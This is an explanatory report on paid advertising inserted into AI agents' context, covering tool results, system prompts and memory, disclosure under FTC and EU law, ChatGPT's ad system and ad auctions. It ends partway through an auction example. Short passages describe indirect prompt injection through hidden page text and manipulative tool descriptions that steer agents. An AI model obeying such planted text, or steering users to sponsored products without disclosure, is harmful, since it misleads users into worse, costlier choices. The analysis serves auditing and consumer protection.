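# Advertising placed in AI agents' context and its effect on what users see

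## How paid text enters an AI agent's context

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task for someone by calling tools, reading the results and acting on them. People use agents to compare products, book travel, pick software and search the web, and the agent reads a lot of text that the user never opens. Advertisers can pay to put their message in that text. An agent ad is promotional content that an advertiser intends an AI agent to read, hoping to change what the agent chooses or says. The agent may ignore the message, or pass it on with or without mentioning the payment.

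Placing ads in agents' context is a new practice. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) examined public servers that supply agents with tools and found evidence of advertising on 0.57% of those they could open. But ads can already reach agents by the same routes as any other information. Judging whether payment has shaped an agent's answer therefore requires knowing what text the model had in its context and who put it there.

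### What the model reads

The only input a language model receives is the text (and sometimes images) that its software supplies, which is called its context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for developers, defines context as the set of tokens (words and pieces of words) available to a model when it produces output. Context includes the system prompt, which holds the instructions a company gives the model before the user writes anything; descriptions of the tools the model may use; data from outside; and the conversation so far. The company that runs the agent and writes the system prompt is called the operator.

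Everything in an AI agent's context arrives as one long stream of text. Developers mark off the parts and train models to give the system prompt more weight than a stray web page, but the stream has no equivalent of the coloured box or separate column that sets an ad apart on a screen. A model can also take in only so much text at once (its context window), and Anthropic describes a further "attention budget" that each added token uses up, with recall getting worse as the context grows. Developers therefore choose carefully what goes in, and a place in the context has value to sellers.

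### One request from start to finish

In an invented example, a user asks an agent for the best headphones under $100 for a daily train commute. The agent will compare seven pairs, priced from $49 to $95. The best pair for this user is the Alder, which costs $79 and runs for 40 hours on a charge. Another pair, the Birch, costs $95 and runs for 30 hours. Its maker pays an 8% commission, or $7.60 per sale, to anyone who refers a buyer. A user steered from the Alder to the Birch spends $16 more and gets 10 fewer hours of battery life.

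The agent's software first assembles the context from the system prompt, tool descriptions, any saved notes about the user, and the user's own words. If the model then needs a product search, it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Many agents send these requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An MCP server offers the tools and is run by a server owner, often a company with no tie to the operator. In the official example (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the call names a tool, "get_weather", with "New York" as its input, and the server returns text giving the temperature and cloud cover.

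For the headphones, the text that comes back might look like this, in the same format:

```
"content": [{
  "type": "text",
  "text": "1. Birch, $95, 30 h battery [Sponsored]
           2. Alder, $79, 40 h battery
           (five more pairs)"
}]
```

This is the tool result, which the software adds to the context before running the model again. The model may then open a couple of review pages, whose text also goes into the context. Anthropic's short definition of an agent is a model "autonomously using tools in a loop", and the loop repeats until the model has enough to write its answer. The user then reads an answer of perhaps four sentences, based on several thousand words of text.

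Some applications show more than the model's text. A Mintlify-hosted course on the protocol describes a final step in which the application presents that text along with any results from the model's tools. A careful user can then open the raw result and find the word "Sponsored" in it. In applications that don't show tool results, the user sees only the four sentences.

### Where the commission can act

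The maker of the Birch can spend its 8% at several points along this path, and a user could notice different things at each one.

The system prompt belongs to the operator, and users do not normally see it. If the headphone maker pays the operator, the operator can promote the headphones with a line in the prompt. *LERA* (2026), a research proposal for auctioning ads inside chatbot answers, shows how ordinary such a line can look. Its system instruction is to integrate a selected ad "smoothly and coherently" into the response. A second instruction supplies the advertiser's description, with a direction to bring in the advertiser's name within three sentences "without mentioning other brands". Applied to the headphones, that would keep the Alder out of the passage about the Birch. An operator's instruction also reaches every conversation the agent has, unlike any single web page.

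A server's owner supplies its tool descriptions, which influence an agent before any search result does because the model reads them to decide which tool to call. Suppose two servers offer product search, and the owner of one earns the commission on the Birch. That owner can describe the tool as the most trusted source for audio equipment and the one to try first. If the model relies on that description, it sends the query to the paid shop instead of the neutral one, even though the description doesn't mention any headphones. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which manipulative wording in tool names and descriptions made agents prefer an attacker's server. Users may be able to read the descriptions when they first connect a server, but they have little reason to study them and would find nothing that looks like an ad.

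Then there is the tool result itself. The server owner controls it, although an ad network or another service further up the chain may have supplied the paid item. Here it matters a good deal what the payment buys. The owner might move the Birch from fifth place to first, which is a sponsored placement: an item that appears, or appears higher, because someone paid. Or the owner might leave the ranking alone and attach an affiliate link, a link that earns its owner a commission if a purchase follows. In that case the $7.60 changes who profits from the sale and may change nothing about the advice. Pouryousef and colleagues draw the same line: affiliate links can sit on results that the server would have returned anyway, while sponsored items can alter which results the agent receives and in what order. Finding a commission is therefore not yet finding a bias. (A server owner who earns from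 some products and not others does have a reason to let the ranking drift.)

Publishers control what appears on their web pages and shop listings, and anyone who buys space there controls part of it. A review site that earns the 8% can call the Birch its top pick, or the manufacturer can rewrite its own product page with agents in mind. Users can inspect this entry point more easily than the others, since the pages are usually public and many agents link to what they read. However, a publisher can hide text from human readers and leave it in the page's code for the agent. In the most dishonest cases, the hidden text contains commands to the agent, an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

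Stored memory is the least obvious route. Many agents write notes to a file outside the context window, and their software loads the notes back in later. Anthropic recommends this technique for long tasks. For example, an agent might recommend the Birch because of the sponsored result, then save the note "prefers Birch headphones" after the user buys it. If the same user asks about earphones for the gym three months later, the software loads the note into the context, and the original ad can influence another recommendation at no extra charge to the manufacturer. The operator stores the note, and some products let users read it, but it shows only a preference, with no sign that an ad contributed to it.

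Labels can get lost in a similar way within a single long task. Anthropic describes "compaction", in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. It calls deleting old tool results one of the safest forms of compaction. That is true for most purposes, but deleting them can remove the line containing "[Sponsored]" while the conclusion that the Birch is a strong candidate stays. The same can happen when an agent gives part of a job to a sub-agent, which may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. Anthropic's guide doesn't discuss advertising or report such a case, but the loss follows from the design, so anyone auditing an agent should check the original tool results as well as what remained at the end.

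### The label is text too

In ordinary online advertising, the search engine or publisher shows a person the ad and its label together, and the person can scroll past the ad or discount what it promises. Disclosure tells people that content is paid for, who paid for it and why it appears. It works because the person who sees the ad also sees the disclosure.

In the tool result above, "[Sponsored]" is plain text, like the price and the battery life, and the model may repeat it, reword it or leave it out. As Pouryousef and colleagues point out, both the ad and the label reach the user only if the model includes them in its answer. A server owner can therefore label an ad properly and the user may still never see the label. The model may also rank the Birch lower because of the label and recommend the Alder without mentioning the ad or the label. An answer with no advertising in it is thus poor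 evidence that the context had none. A recommendation for the Birch doesn't prove that payment influenced the model either, since the Birch might be the right choice for some other user.

Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, use simple notation to distinguish "static" from "generative" advertisements. A user sends a query *x*, and the system draws on pieces of information *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, which may be the model's own knowledge, documents or tool results, to generate an output *y*. A static ad looks the same to every viewer and appears next to *y* without changing it, while a generative ad enters through the *z*'s and changes *y* itself. In their example, someone asks for the best running shoes under $100, and a new company has paid for its shoe to come up among the established brands. A browser can block a static ad and leave the rest of the page as it was, but blocking can't recover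 the answer the model would have given without the sponsor, because the system never generated it.

Wu and Bao also sketch how a system could keep track of sponsored text. For each query, it would make two tool calls at once, one for ordinary content and one for ads. It would then wrap the sponsored text in a special tag before the model reads it, and record which sources contributed to each part of the answer. This would greatly help an auditor. The tag alone changes little for the user, because it is also in the context, and someone still has to make sure that the answer includes a notice.

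Advertisers give up control as well. *AdSteer* (2026), which proposes a method for integrating ads into generated text, argues that when ads are placed in the context, their presentation depends entirely on the model. Brand names may not appear intact, and the ad often reads as an abrupt intrusion. The maker of the Birch could pay for a place in the context and get a sentence that puts people off.

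The loss of an ad's label is avoidable. *CHO-Bench* (2026) describes how ChatGPT displays its ad cards below the response, where ordinary software can draw the label and the model cannot drop it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) software library also includes an "audience" annotation, which a server can use to mark content as intended for the user, the assistant or both. The receiving application can use the mark when deciding what to display. But the annotation is optional, and the MCP documentation leaves each application to decide how to manage the context it receives. The server owner, the operator or the model can therefore still drop the word "Sponsored" before it reaches the screen.

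### Two early statements of the idea

In a blog post, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz described the commercial logic of what he called invisible ads. The post probably dates from August 2024 or soon after, because it considers what would follow if the antitrust case against Google Search "holds", and *A Microsoft victory and Mozilla defeat* (Rogelberg, 2024) dates the ruling against Google to 5 August of that year. Tunguz starts from the fact that AI search puts a user's query and the relevant web pages together into the context window. In his example, someone asks for the best fizzy drink for health-conscious people. The model has picked up wrong calorie figures for a new Pepsi mushroom cola, so Pepsi pays to insert a correction. Coca-Cola, which has its own mushroom drink, pays to include its view too. Both pay by the word, and the result is "an ad auction for limited space in the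 context window".

The example is cleverly chosen, because Pepsi's payment makes the answer more accurate. But per-word pricing doesn't favour accuracy, and Coca-Cola can buy words on the same terms. Tunguz grants that users may not know what is sponsored, but he still expects this kind of advertising to succeed, partly because people who have seen AI systems make things up are already sceptical. That scepticism seems a weak safeguard, since a general distrust of chatbots doesn't help a reader tell which sentence Pepsi bought. In February 2026 Tunguz announced in *AdSense for AI* that his firm was leading a $20.5 million investment in Koah, a company that places ads in AI applications, so he now has a financial interest in the question. Another company, ZeroClick, now sells what it calls "paid context", according to *In-AI Advertising*, an interview with ZeroClick's founder on the podcast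 The Cognitive Revolution.

*Advertising to Agents*, a blog post by Cendyne (8 August 2025), imagines a near future in which a man asks Siri for a taco place. Siri suggests Los Tres Hermanos, where tacos cost five dollars, and doesn't mention Burrito Shack, which is cheaper and just as well rated. The owner of Los Tres Hermanos had paid an ad aggregator to show her restaurant in search results and on web pages nearby. Without her knowledge, the aggregator also placed it at the start or end of the context window in automated searches. If the market develops this way, advertisers may honestly but wrongly deny paying to influence agents. Cendyne suggests that operators might accept the arrangement because search results with ads would cost them less than results without.

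The post also argues that ads in spoken replies and text messages will be disclosed less well because there is so little room, whereas a search page has space to label every ad. The argument has some merit, but "sponsored" is one word, and Siri's reply had room for the price of the tacos.

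## Deciding what counts as an advertisement and what must be disclosed

Sellers write much of what a shopping agent reads, and most of that text is ordinary product information. An auditor needs a way to identify the paid text and a standard for what the user should be told about it. US and EU law both offer standards, but these were written for people looking at ads, so they fit agents imperfectly.

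### Five classes of commercial text

| Class | Question to ask | Example with the Birch headphones |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored placement | Did someone pay for this item to appear, or to appear higher? | The maker pays a shopping server to list the Birch first. |
| Affiliate link | Does someone earn a commission if the user buys through this link? | The server owner gets $7.60 for each Birch sold. |
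| Self-promotion | Does whoever supplied the text also sell the product? | The maker runs its own server, which returns only its own headphones. |
| Unpaid optimisation | Did the seller edit its own page to suit AI systems, without paying for a place? | The maker rewrites its product page around the phrase "best for commuting". |
| Covert manipulation | Is the text invisible to people, or does it give the agent orders? | Hidden text in the page's code tells agents to rank the Birch first. |

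The fourth class is writing or editing pages so that AI systems cite or recommend them more often, which marketers call generative engine optimisation (GEO). The classes can overlap. For example, a page with a hidden command may also carry an affiliate link, so all five questions are worth asking about each item.

In their codebook for classifying tool results, Pouryousef and colleagues count only the first two classes as ads. They looked for evidence of a paid relationship: a mark such as "sponsored" or "promoted", a verifiable affiliate link, or a statement in the response or the server's documentation. They coded any other commercial result as organic, meaning unpaid. This rule is sensible for counting ads, but a result is also coded as organic if someone secretly paid for it and left no evidence. An auditor who finds nothing should therefore record "no evidence of payment" rather than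 the stronger finding "unpaid".

A keyword search isn't enough to identify advertising. One team's search flagged 2,037 software packages, but 762 of them had nothing to do with advertising. "Ad" matched Active Directory, a Microsoft product, and "sponsor" matched the sponsors of clinical trials.

### Borderline cases

Sometimes a good result also earns the server owner money. Suppose a shop pays the owner 8% on all seven pairs of headphones, and the server lists the Alder first because it suits the query best. The Alder's link is an affiliate link, and the owner should disclose the commission. But the commission gives the owner little reason to prefer one pair to another, since it differs only with the price, such as $7.60 on the Birch and $6.32 on the Alder. To find out whether the payment affected the ranking, the auditor has to ask whether the item would have appeared in the same place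 without it.

A tool that copies listings from a marketplace may also copy the marketplace's own labelled ads, from which the tool's owner earns nothing. Pouryousef and colleagues count these tools separately, which makes sense for a study of who profits from servers, but for the user the item is still a sponsored placement. Other packages add commission links only if the person who installs them supplies an affiliate identifier, so the same code can produce ads in one installation and none in another.

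Wu and Bao describe paid influence that doesn't look like advertising. An operator could tell a coding assistant to use commercial software where an open-source alternative exists, or a scientific publisher could pay for AI research assistants to favour its journals. The user would see working code or a list of citations. Both are sponsored placements, because someone paid for the item to appear. A harder case arises when a company trains its next model on conversations that contained ads. The model may go on favouring the advertised brand with no paid text in its context for an auditor to classify.

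### The five parts of a disclosure

Pouryousef and colleagues drew up a checklist from two sources: guidance from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive business practices, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online services. It has five items:

1. A sponsored label: a plain word such as "Sponsored" or "Ad" on the item itself.
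2. The advertiser's name: the maker of the Birch, for example, and not just the ad network that passed the ad along.
3. The reason for selection: why this ad appeared for this request.
4. The commercial relationship: who earns money and for what, such as 8% of each sale.
5. Separation from unpaid results: a clear boundary between the paid items and the rest.

None of the 6,499 ads that they checked had all five. Their remedy is an annotation on each ad in an MCP result, which would also give the link's destination, because many ad links pass through a redirect that conceals the shop. With invented field names, the Birch's entry might look like this:

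```
{ "name": "Birch", "price": 95,
  "ad": {
    "label": "Sponsored",
    "advertiser": "Birch Audio",
    "reason": "Request mentioned headphones",
    "relationship": "Server earns 8% of each sale",
    "destination": "birch-audio.example"
  } }
```

The application can show these fields as a label on the screen, whatever the model writes. This still relies on the server owner to fill them in honestly, but an auditor can check them against the affiliate codes in the links.

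The checklist needs to be run twice, once on the tool result and once on the answer the user sees. If the tool result passes and the answer fails, the disclosure was dropped between the two. If both fail, the server owner probably never provided a disclosure.

### What US law requires

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it would probably affect what they choose or do. In December 2015 the FTC (2015) told businesses that an ad is deceptive if people can't readily identify it as one. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* explains how the agency applies Section 5 to commercial messages in any medium. The FTC judges the "net impression" of the whole ad, which can be deceptive even if it misleads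 only a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

Search engines offer the closest precedent for agents. The FTC holds that people expect search results to be ranked by relevance, using impartial criteria, so selling a higher rank without clear disclosure is deceptive. Someone who asks an agent for the best headphones under $100 presumably expects the same. A misleading format can also deceive people even when every claim about the product is true, so in Tunguz's mushroom cola example, Pepsi's correction of its calorie figures would still need a label.

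The FTC's endorsement guides also require disclosure of a connection between an endorser and a seller if the audience wouldn't reasonably expect it and it might affect the endorsement's credibility. The 2015 statement quotes this rule as it was worded before a 2023 revision. The rule seems to fit a review site that earns 8% on the Birch and calls it the top pick. It fits an agent less well because the agent earns nothing itself, so the duty would fall more naturally on the operator or server owner who takes the commission.

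Self-promotion can also break the law when it is presented as independent. The FTC brought a case against sellers of children's dietary supplements over a website they presented as the work of an independent scientific organisation. A headphone maker that runs a comparison server that it presents as neutral should expect the same objection, even though no outside advertiser has paid it.

The FTC's disclosure standards assume a human audience. The agency has asked for type large enough to notice, audio slow enough to follow and wording in the same language as the ad. It ultimately judges a disclosure by whether reasonable consumers recognise the ad as an ad. Text that only an agent reads can't mislead a consumer directly, so Section 5 of the FTC Act would have to apply through the answer that the text helps to produce. A "[Sponsored]" label that users see only if they open the tool result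 probably wouldn't make up for a misleading answer, because the FTC already rejects disclosures that people see only after clicking on a disguised ad.

The 2015 statement doesn't settle who would be liable if the server owner labelled the Birch and the model dropped the label. The owner could point to the label, and the operator could reply that it never sold an ad.

The FTC makes an exception that advertisers might try to use. When a branded product merely appears in entertainment and nobody makes an objective claim about it, the FTC considers that knowing about the payment is unlikely to change what viewers do. A designer handbag in an AI-drawn portrait might qualify. A coding assistant's choice of a sponsor's software fits the exception poorly, because the user may have to pay for that software and maintain it for years.

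### What EU law requires

Article 26 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies to "providers of online platforms" that show ads. For each ad, users must be able to identify in real time that it is an ad, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it if that is someone else, and the main parameters that determined who would see it. The five-part checklist has no separate item for who paid. If a retailer pays to promote the Birch, an auditor applying the EU text should look for both the retailer's name and the maker's.

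Whether Article 26 covers a service depends on the definitions in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*. An online platform stores information at a user's request and spreads it to the public. A marketplace where sellers post listings clearly qualifies, and *I Might Be A Platform*, from the advertising industry body EDAA, gives second-hand marketplaces as an example. A chatbot normally gives its answer to one person, so it doesn't obviously qualify. A tool server qualifies only if it publishes material that other people supplied, so one that searches its owner's own catalogue does not.

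If an agent reads a sponsored listing from a marketplace that counts as a platform, the user could be the "recipient" the DSA protects. A recipient must be a natural or legal person, which an agent is not, but the user could be using the service through the agent. On that reading, the user must be able to identify the ad, so a label that stays in the tool result is not enough. This reading is plausible, but the DSA doesn't address agents, and the marketplace can't control what the model repeats.

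The definition of an advertisement leaves further gaps, because the platform must be paid "specifically for promoting that information". A fee for first place meets this test, a commission on a result that would have appeared anyway is arguable, and a firm promoting its own product on its own service falls outside the definition. Article 26 also requires platforms to let users declare that their own posts are commercial, and to show that declaration to others, whether or not anyone paid the platform. But influencers often don't declare their commercial posts, according to the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*.

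On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which places it under the DSA's strictest tier (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The category is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for this in February, on the ground that a service which composes answers from the web is still a search engine. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Commission described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service".

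OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the obligations that follow from ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that OpenAI must then cover its advertising system in its risk assessment and publish a repository of its ads under Article 39. They also note that it is unsettled whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right.

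Read literally, the DSA doesn't extend the duty to label each ad to ChatGPT under its new designation as a search engine. The DSA defines search engines separately from online platforms, and Article 26, which sets out that duty, names only platforms. The ad repository would also probably miss ads that third parties place in an agent's context. OpenAI sells the ads that ChatGPT now shows in 31 European countries, and says it labels them clearly and doesn't let them influence the answers. But if an unrelated server inserts a paid listing into ChatGPT's context, OpenAI has received no payment for it and may not know it is an ad.

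### The argument over new rules

In May 2025, Wu and Bao argued that governments should regulate commercial influence in AI systems. Regulators can check a copy of a static ad against the rules, but a generative ad is different for each user and may change when the same user asks again. A regulator who receives a complaint may therefore be unable to reproduce the offending answer. Users also tend to trust AI output as objective. Wu and Bao propose four principles for AI systems: faithfulness, utility, privacy and provenance.

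The utility principle limits how much an ad may worsen an answer. If *U* measures an answer's usefulness, then

*U*(answer with ad) ≥ α × *U*(answer without ad),

where α is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. Suppose testers rate the answer recommending the Alder 8 out of 10 and the sponsored answer recommending the Birch 6. With α at 0.7 the sponsored answer passes, because it needs only 5.6. With α at 0.8 it needs 6.4 and fails. Whoever sets α therefore decides how much bad advice a sponsor can buy, and a company that sells ads shouldn't set it alone.

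The faithfulness principle requires the answer to match the sponsor's text, so a false battery claim passes if the model copies it accurately. The privacy principle lets users keep their personal data out of ad selection, but they would still get ads. Provenance, the record of sources, seems the most useful of the four principles to a regulator because it would preserve the evidence needed to support a complaint.

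Opponents of new rules can reply that Section 5 already covers deception in any medium. The FTC has applied it to infomercials, fake book reviews and fake news sites without waiting for a special law on each. Agent ads are still rare, and rules written now might suit formats that soon disappear. Labels can also lose their meaning through overuse. If every commission requires the word "Sponsored", users can't tell from the label whether an Alder ranked first on merit or a Birch bought its place. These are good reasons to avoid a detailed code, but the FTC still can't act on an answer if nobody kept a record of it. A narrow duty to keep tool results and answers for a time would help it enforce the existing law.

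In the US, the FTC proposed something much broader on 1 July 2026, when it announced a draft policy statement on "Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems". Keith Fentonmiller writes in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the draft treats developers as likely to be committing false advertising whenever they steer a model towards objectives that users don't expect. A hidden commission would seem to be a clear example. However, Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* describes a warning to companies that alter outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states. The draft is a proposal about how to read existing law, not a rule on advertising in agents. It was open for comment until 31 July, according to Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026).

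Fentonmiller objects that the draft identifies no deceived consumer and ignores the First Amendment, which the Supreme Court has held fully protects video games. This objection has force against a government agency that wants to judge the accuracy of chatbots in general, but it is much weaker against a duty to disclose payment, which would leave the operator free to recommend the Birch.

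## Finding out who paid and how the space is sold

The maker of the Birch can pay to reach people who use AI agents in several ways, which reward different behaviour and leave different evidence. It can pay a chatbot company each time someone sees its ad, or only when someone clicks. It can offer the 8% commission to whoever brings in a buyer. It can pay an operator to have the agent favour its brand. Or it can give a budget to an ad network, which finds places for the ad and shares the money with whoever controls those places.

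### What the money buys

Advertisers can pay per thousand views (CPM) or per click (CPC). OpenAI first sold ChatGPT ads by the view, then added payment per click. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* describes a click as a sign that the ad was relevant. PPC Land's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT Ads Manager to all US businesses with CPC bidding* reports a default maximum bid of $60 per thousand views. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. At $60 per thousand views and $4 per click, the two methods cost the same when 15 of every thousand views lead to a click.

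If one click in ten leads to a sale, a maker paying $4 per click spends $40 to sell one pair of Birch headphones, compared with $7.60 in commission. Commission also carries no risk for the maker, who pays only after a purchase. The server owner or publisher takes on that risk, earning nothing unless the user buys, and so has a reason to push for a sale. Someone paid per view has no direct stake in what the user buys, but gains from longer conversations because they have room for more ads.

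How an advertiser is billed doesn't always reveal what the ad system is optimized for. OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* describes a system that predicts how likely a user is to take the action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase, and uses that prediction to set the auction bid, though the advertiser still pays per click or per view.

| Deal | When the advertiser owes money | What an auditor can look for |
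|---|---|---|
| Per view | The ad appears | A label, or the seller's delivery records |
| Per click | Someone opens the link | A redirect or campaign code in the link |
| Commission | The user buys | An affiliate code in the link |
| Fee for preference | Whenever the contract sets | The system prompt, or the contract itself |
| Ad network | Any of the above, with the network taking a share | The network's code in the server or agent software |

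A campaign code is weaker evidence of payment than an affiliate code, since companies also put campaign codes in their own newsletters, where they pay no one for placement. A fee for favoring a product is the hardest deal to detect, because the operator holds both the prompt and the contract. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reviewed public documentation up to May 2026 and found no working product that disclosed an open auction for space inside the generated answer. A private contract wouldn't appear in such a review.

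An ad network is a company that sits between the advertiser and the agent. Typically, a server owner installs the network's code. When an agent searches for headphones, for example, the code sends the network some details of the request, receives an ad and adds it to the tool result. A developer can also build the code into the agent's own software. An auditor who finds a network's name in the code learns who delivered the ad, but only the network's records are likely to show who paid for it. The advertiser may not know where its ad ran, as in Cendyne's story of the taco restaurant.

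Software that reads ads also makes it harder to count views and clicks. An agent may load a sponsored listing and discard it before any person sees it, or open a link while comparing prices. OpenAI already warns advertisers that visits by its own ad-checking software, which it doesn't charge for, may look like paid traffic in their statistics.

### ChatGPT's ads

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test covered logged-in adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. People on the Free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day. On 31 August, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ad revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year and that most campaigns were now bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as sales. By 21 October, the totals were 89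 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

The ad appears below the answer with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link, so users can usually see who paid. The money may still have passed through another firm. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* cites three people familiar with the deals, who say that advertisers use software from Magnite and PubMatic, two ad-technology companies, to set budgets, place bids and upload ads.

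OpenAI's system chooses an ad using the current conversation, the text of the ad and "context hints" from the advertiser about where its product might be relevant. It can also use past chats if the user has personalisation switched on. OpenAI says advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views, and never see the conversations. It also said at launch that it would keep ads away from health, mental health and politics.

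According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the ad system runs separately from reply generation, so a delay in finding an ad doesn't hold up the answer. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and looks for ads with similar embeddings. A specially trained language model also processes the chat and selects candidate ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom model that interprets intent across several messages and runs the auctions.

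This arrangement lets the conversation influence the ad without showing the ad to the model that writes the answer, which fits OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence answers. However, the description comes from OpenAI, and an outsider can't confirm it by looking at the screen. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines the separate question of who sees the ads.

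### Sponsored Agents

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks an ad can chat with an agent sponsored by a business instead of going to the business's website. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reports that the test involves selected US advertisers and quotes OpenAI as saying that the conversation is "distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers". The conversation has its own label and is separate from the chat in which the ad appeared.

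An observer had found the option in OpenAI's ad-buying software some weeks earlier. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format where the click opens a conversation* (2026), OpenAI first reads the advertiser's website and builds a profile of the business. The advertiser then adds its own instructions, product lists, forms to collect customers' details and MCP tools that supply live data.

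The advertiser thus controls much of what the Sponsored Agent has in its context. If the maker of the Birch sponsors one, it can instruct the agent to recommend the Birch and never mention the Alder. I expect few users to be misled about who is paying, since they have clicked an ad to get there. They may still trust the agent's comparisons more than they would trust a brochure, because the agent answers their own questions and appears inside ChatGPT. An auditor should treat the whole conversation as an ad and check whether anything said in it later appears in ChatGPT's memory of the user.

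### Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and Anthropic

Google puts ads above, below and, in some countries, inside AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. Qiu and Mei explain that advertisers don't bid for these places separately, because Google draws the ads from existing search, shopping and automated campaigns. An advertiser may therefore appear in an AI Overview without having chosen to. They found no official description of a paid ad product for Google's Gemini app as of May 2026.

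Microsoft places ads below the answers in its Copilot assistant and selects them using the whole conversation in that session. A short passage, which Microsoft calls an "ad voice", introduces each ad and explains how it relates to the conversation. The passage tells the user why the ad was selected, which is one of the five parts of a disclosure, but it also works as a sales pitch.

Perplexity, an AI search company, has given up advertising. *The Era of Ad-Supported AI* (2026), an article from Creati.ai, attributes the decision to concern about user trust. Perplexity still shows products and lets US users buy them directly, but says that an algorithm ranks the listings and that advertisers can't pay to appear among them. It could still earn commissions on the purchases, so an auditor should ask about those too.

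Anthropic makes the broadest commitment. It promises that its assistant, Claude, will carry no sponsored links beside conversations, that advertisers will not influence Claude's responses, and that those responses will not include product placements the user didn't ask for. Simon, in *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*, attributes this to Anthropic's focus on business customers, which gives it less need for consumer advertising. The commitment covers what Anthropic sells and what it lets Claude do, but it can't stop a server owner from putting a paid listing in a tool result that Claude reads.

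Simon thinks refusals of this kind may not last. Google's founders once wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers, but Google now earns most of its revenue from ads. So an auditor should record the date of any policy as well as its wording.

### How a relevance-weighted auction works

OpenAI sells space in ChatGPT through a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Its help page gives no formula, but in the standard version, the platform multiplies each bid by a prediction of how relevant the ad is, and the highest score wins. The winner then pays the lowest bid that would have kept it in first place.

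Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about headphones for commuting. A seller of phone cases bids $2.00 per click and the maker of the Birch bids $1.50. The system gives the phone cases a relevance of 0.3 and the Birch 0.5.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-case seller | $2.00 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Maker of the Birch | $1.50 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The Birch's maker wins with the lower bid and pays 0.60 ÷ 0.5 = $1.20 per click, because at that price its score would equal the phone-case seller's 0.60.

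Under this rule, a less relevant ad needs a higher bid to win. To overtake the Birch, the phone-case seller would have to bid more than $2.50, and it would pay $2.50 for each click. A car insurer with a relevance of 0.05 would need to bid more than $15. The rule also suits a platform that charges by the click, because an ad that nobody clicks earns it nothing. If the relevance figure is the chance of a click, each score is the amount the platform could expect to earn per view if the advertiser paid its full bid.

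Advertisers in this auction do best by bidding what a click is worth to them. If a click is worth $1.50 to the maker of the Birch, a bid of $1.30 would still win, and the price would still be $1.20. A bid of $1.10 would lose space that was worth more than its price. A bid above $1.50 would change the result only if the price was also above $1.50, and then the maker would lose money. This holds when the auction sells one place, but when several places sell at different prices, the common "generalised" second-price auction can reward bidding less than a click is worth.

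Relevance in this sense is very different from good advice. The Birch is highly relevant to a question about headphones, even though the Alder costs less and lasts longer. If the maker of the Alder doesn't bid, the Alder isn't in the auction. A prediction based on clicks can also favour ads with exaggerated claims.

The rule also depends on competition. If the car insurer is the only bidder, it wins unless the platform sets a minimum score. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported in August that the ads drew clicks at a reasonable rate but that problems came after the click. Too few suitable advertisers or poor predictions could produce that result. The later deals to fill unused ad space suggest that OpenAI had more ad slots than suitable bids in at least some conversations.

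### When the answer itself contains the ad

When a platform auctions space for a card below an answer, the item for sale is fixed. Researchers have also designed auctions for the text of the answer, where the platform must decide how much of that text an advertiser can buy.

Duetting and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, proposed an early design that holds an auction for every token. Each advertiser supplies its own language model, which gives probabilities for the next token, and a single number as its bid. The objective is a combined set of probabilities that stays close to what all the advertisers want, with more weight for those who bid more. In the simplest version, the platform takes a weighted average. If the Birch maker's model gives "Birch" a probability of 0.9, the Alder maker's model gives it 0.1, and they bid $3 and $1, then

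(3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.7,

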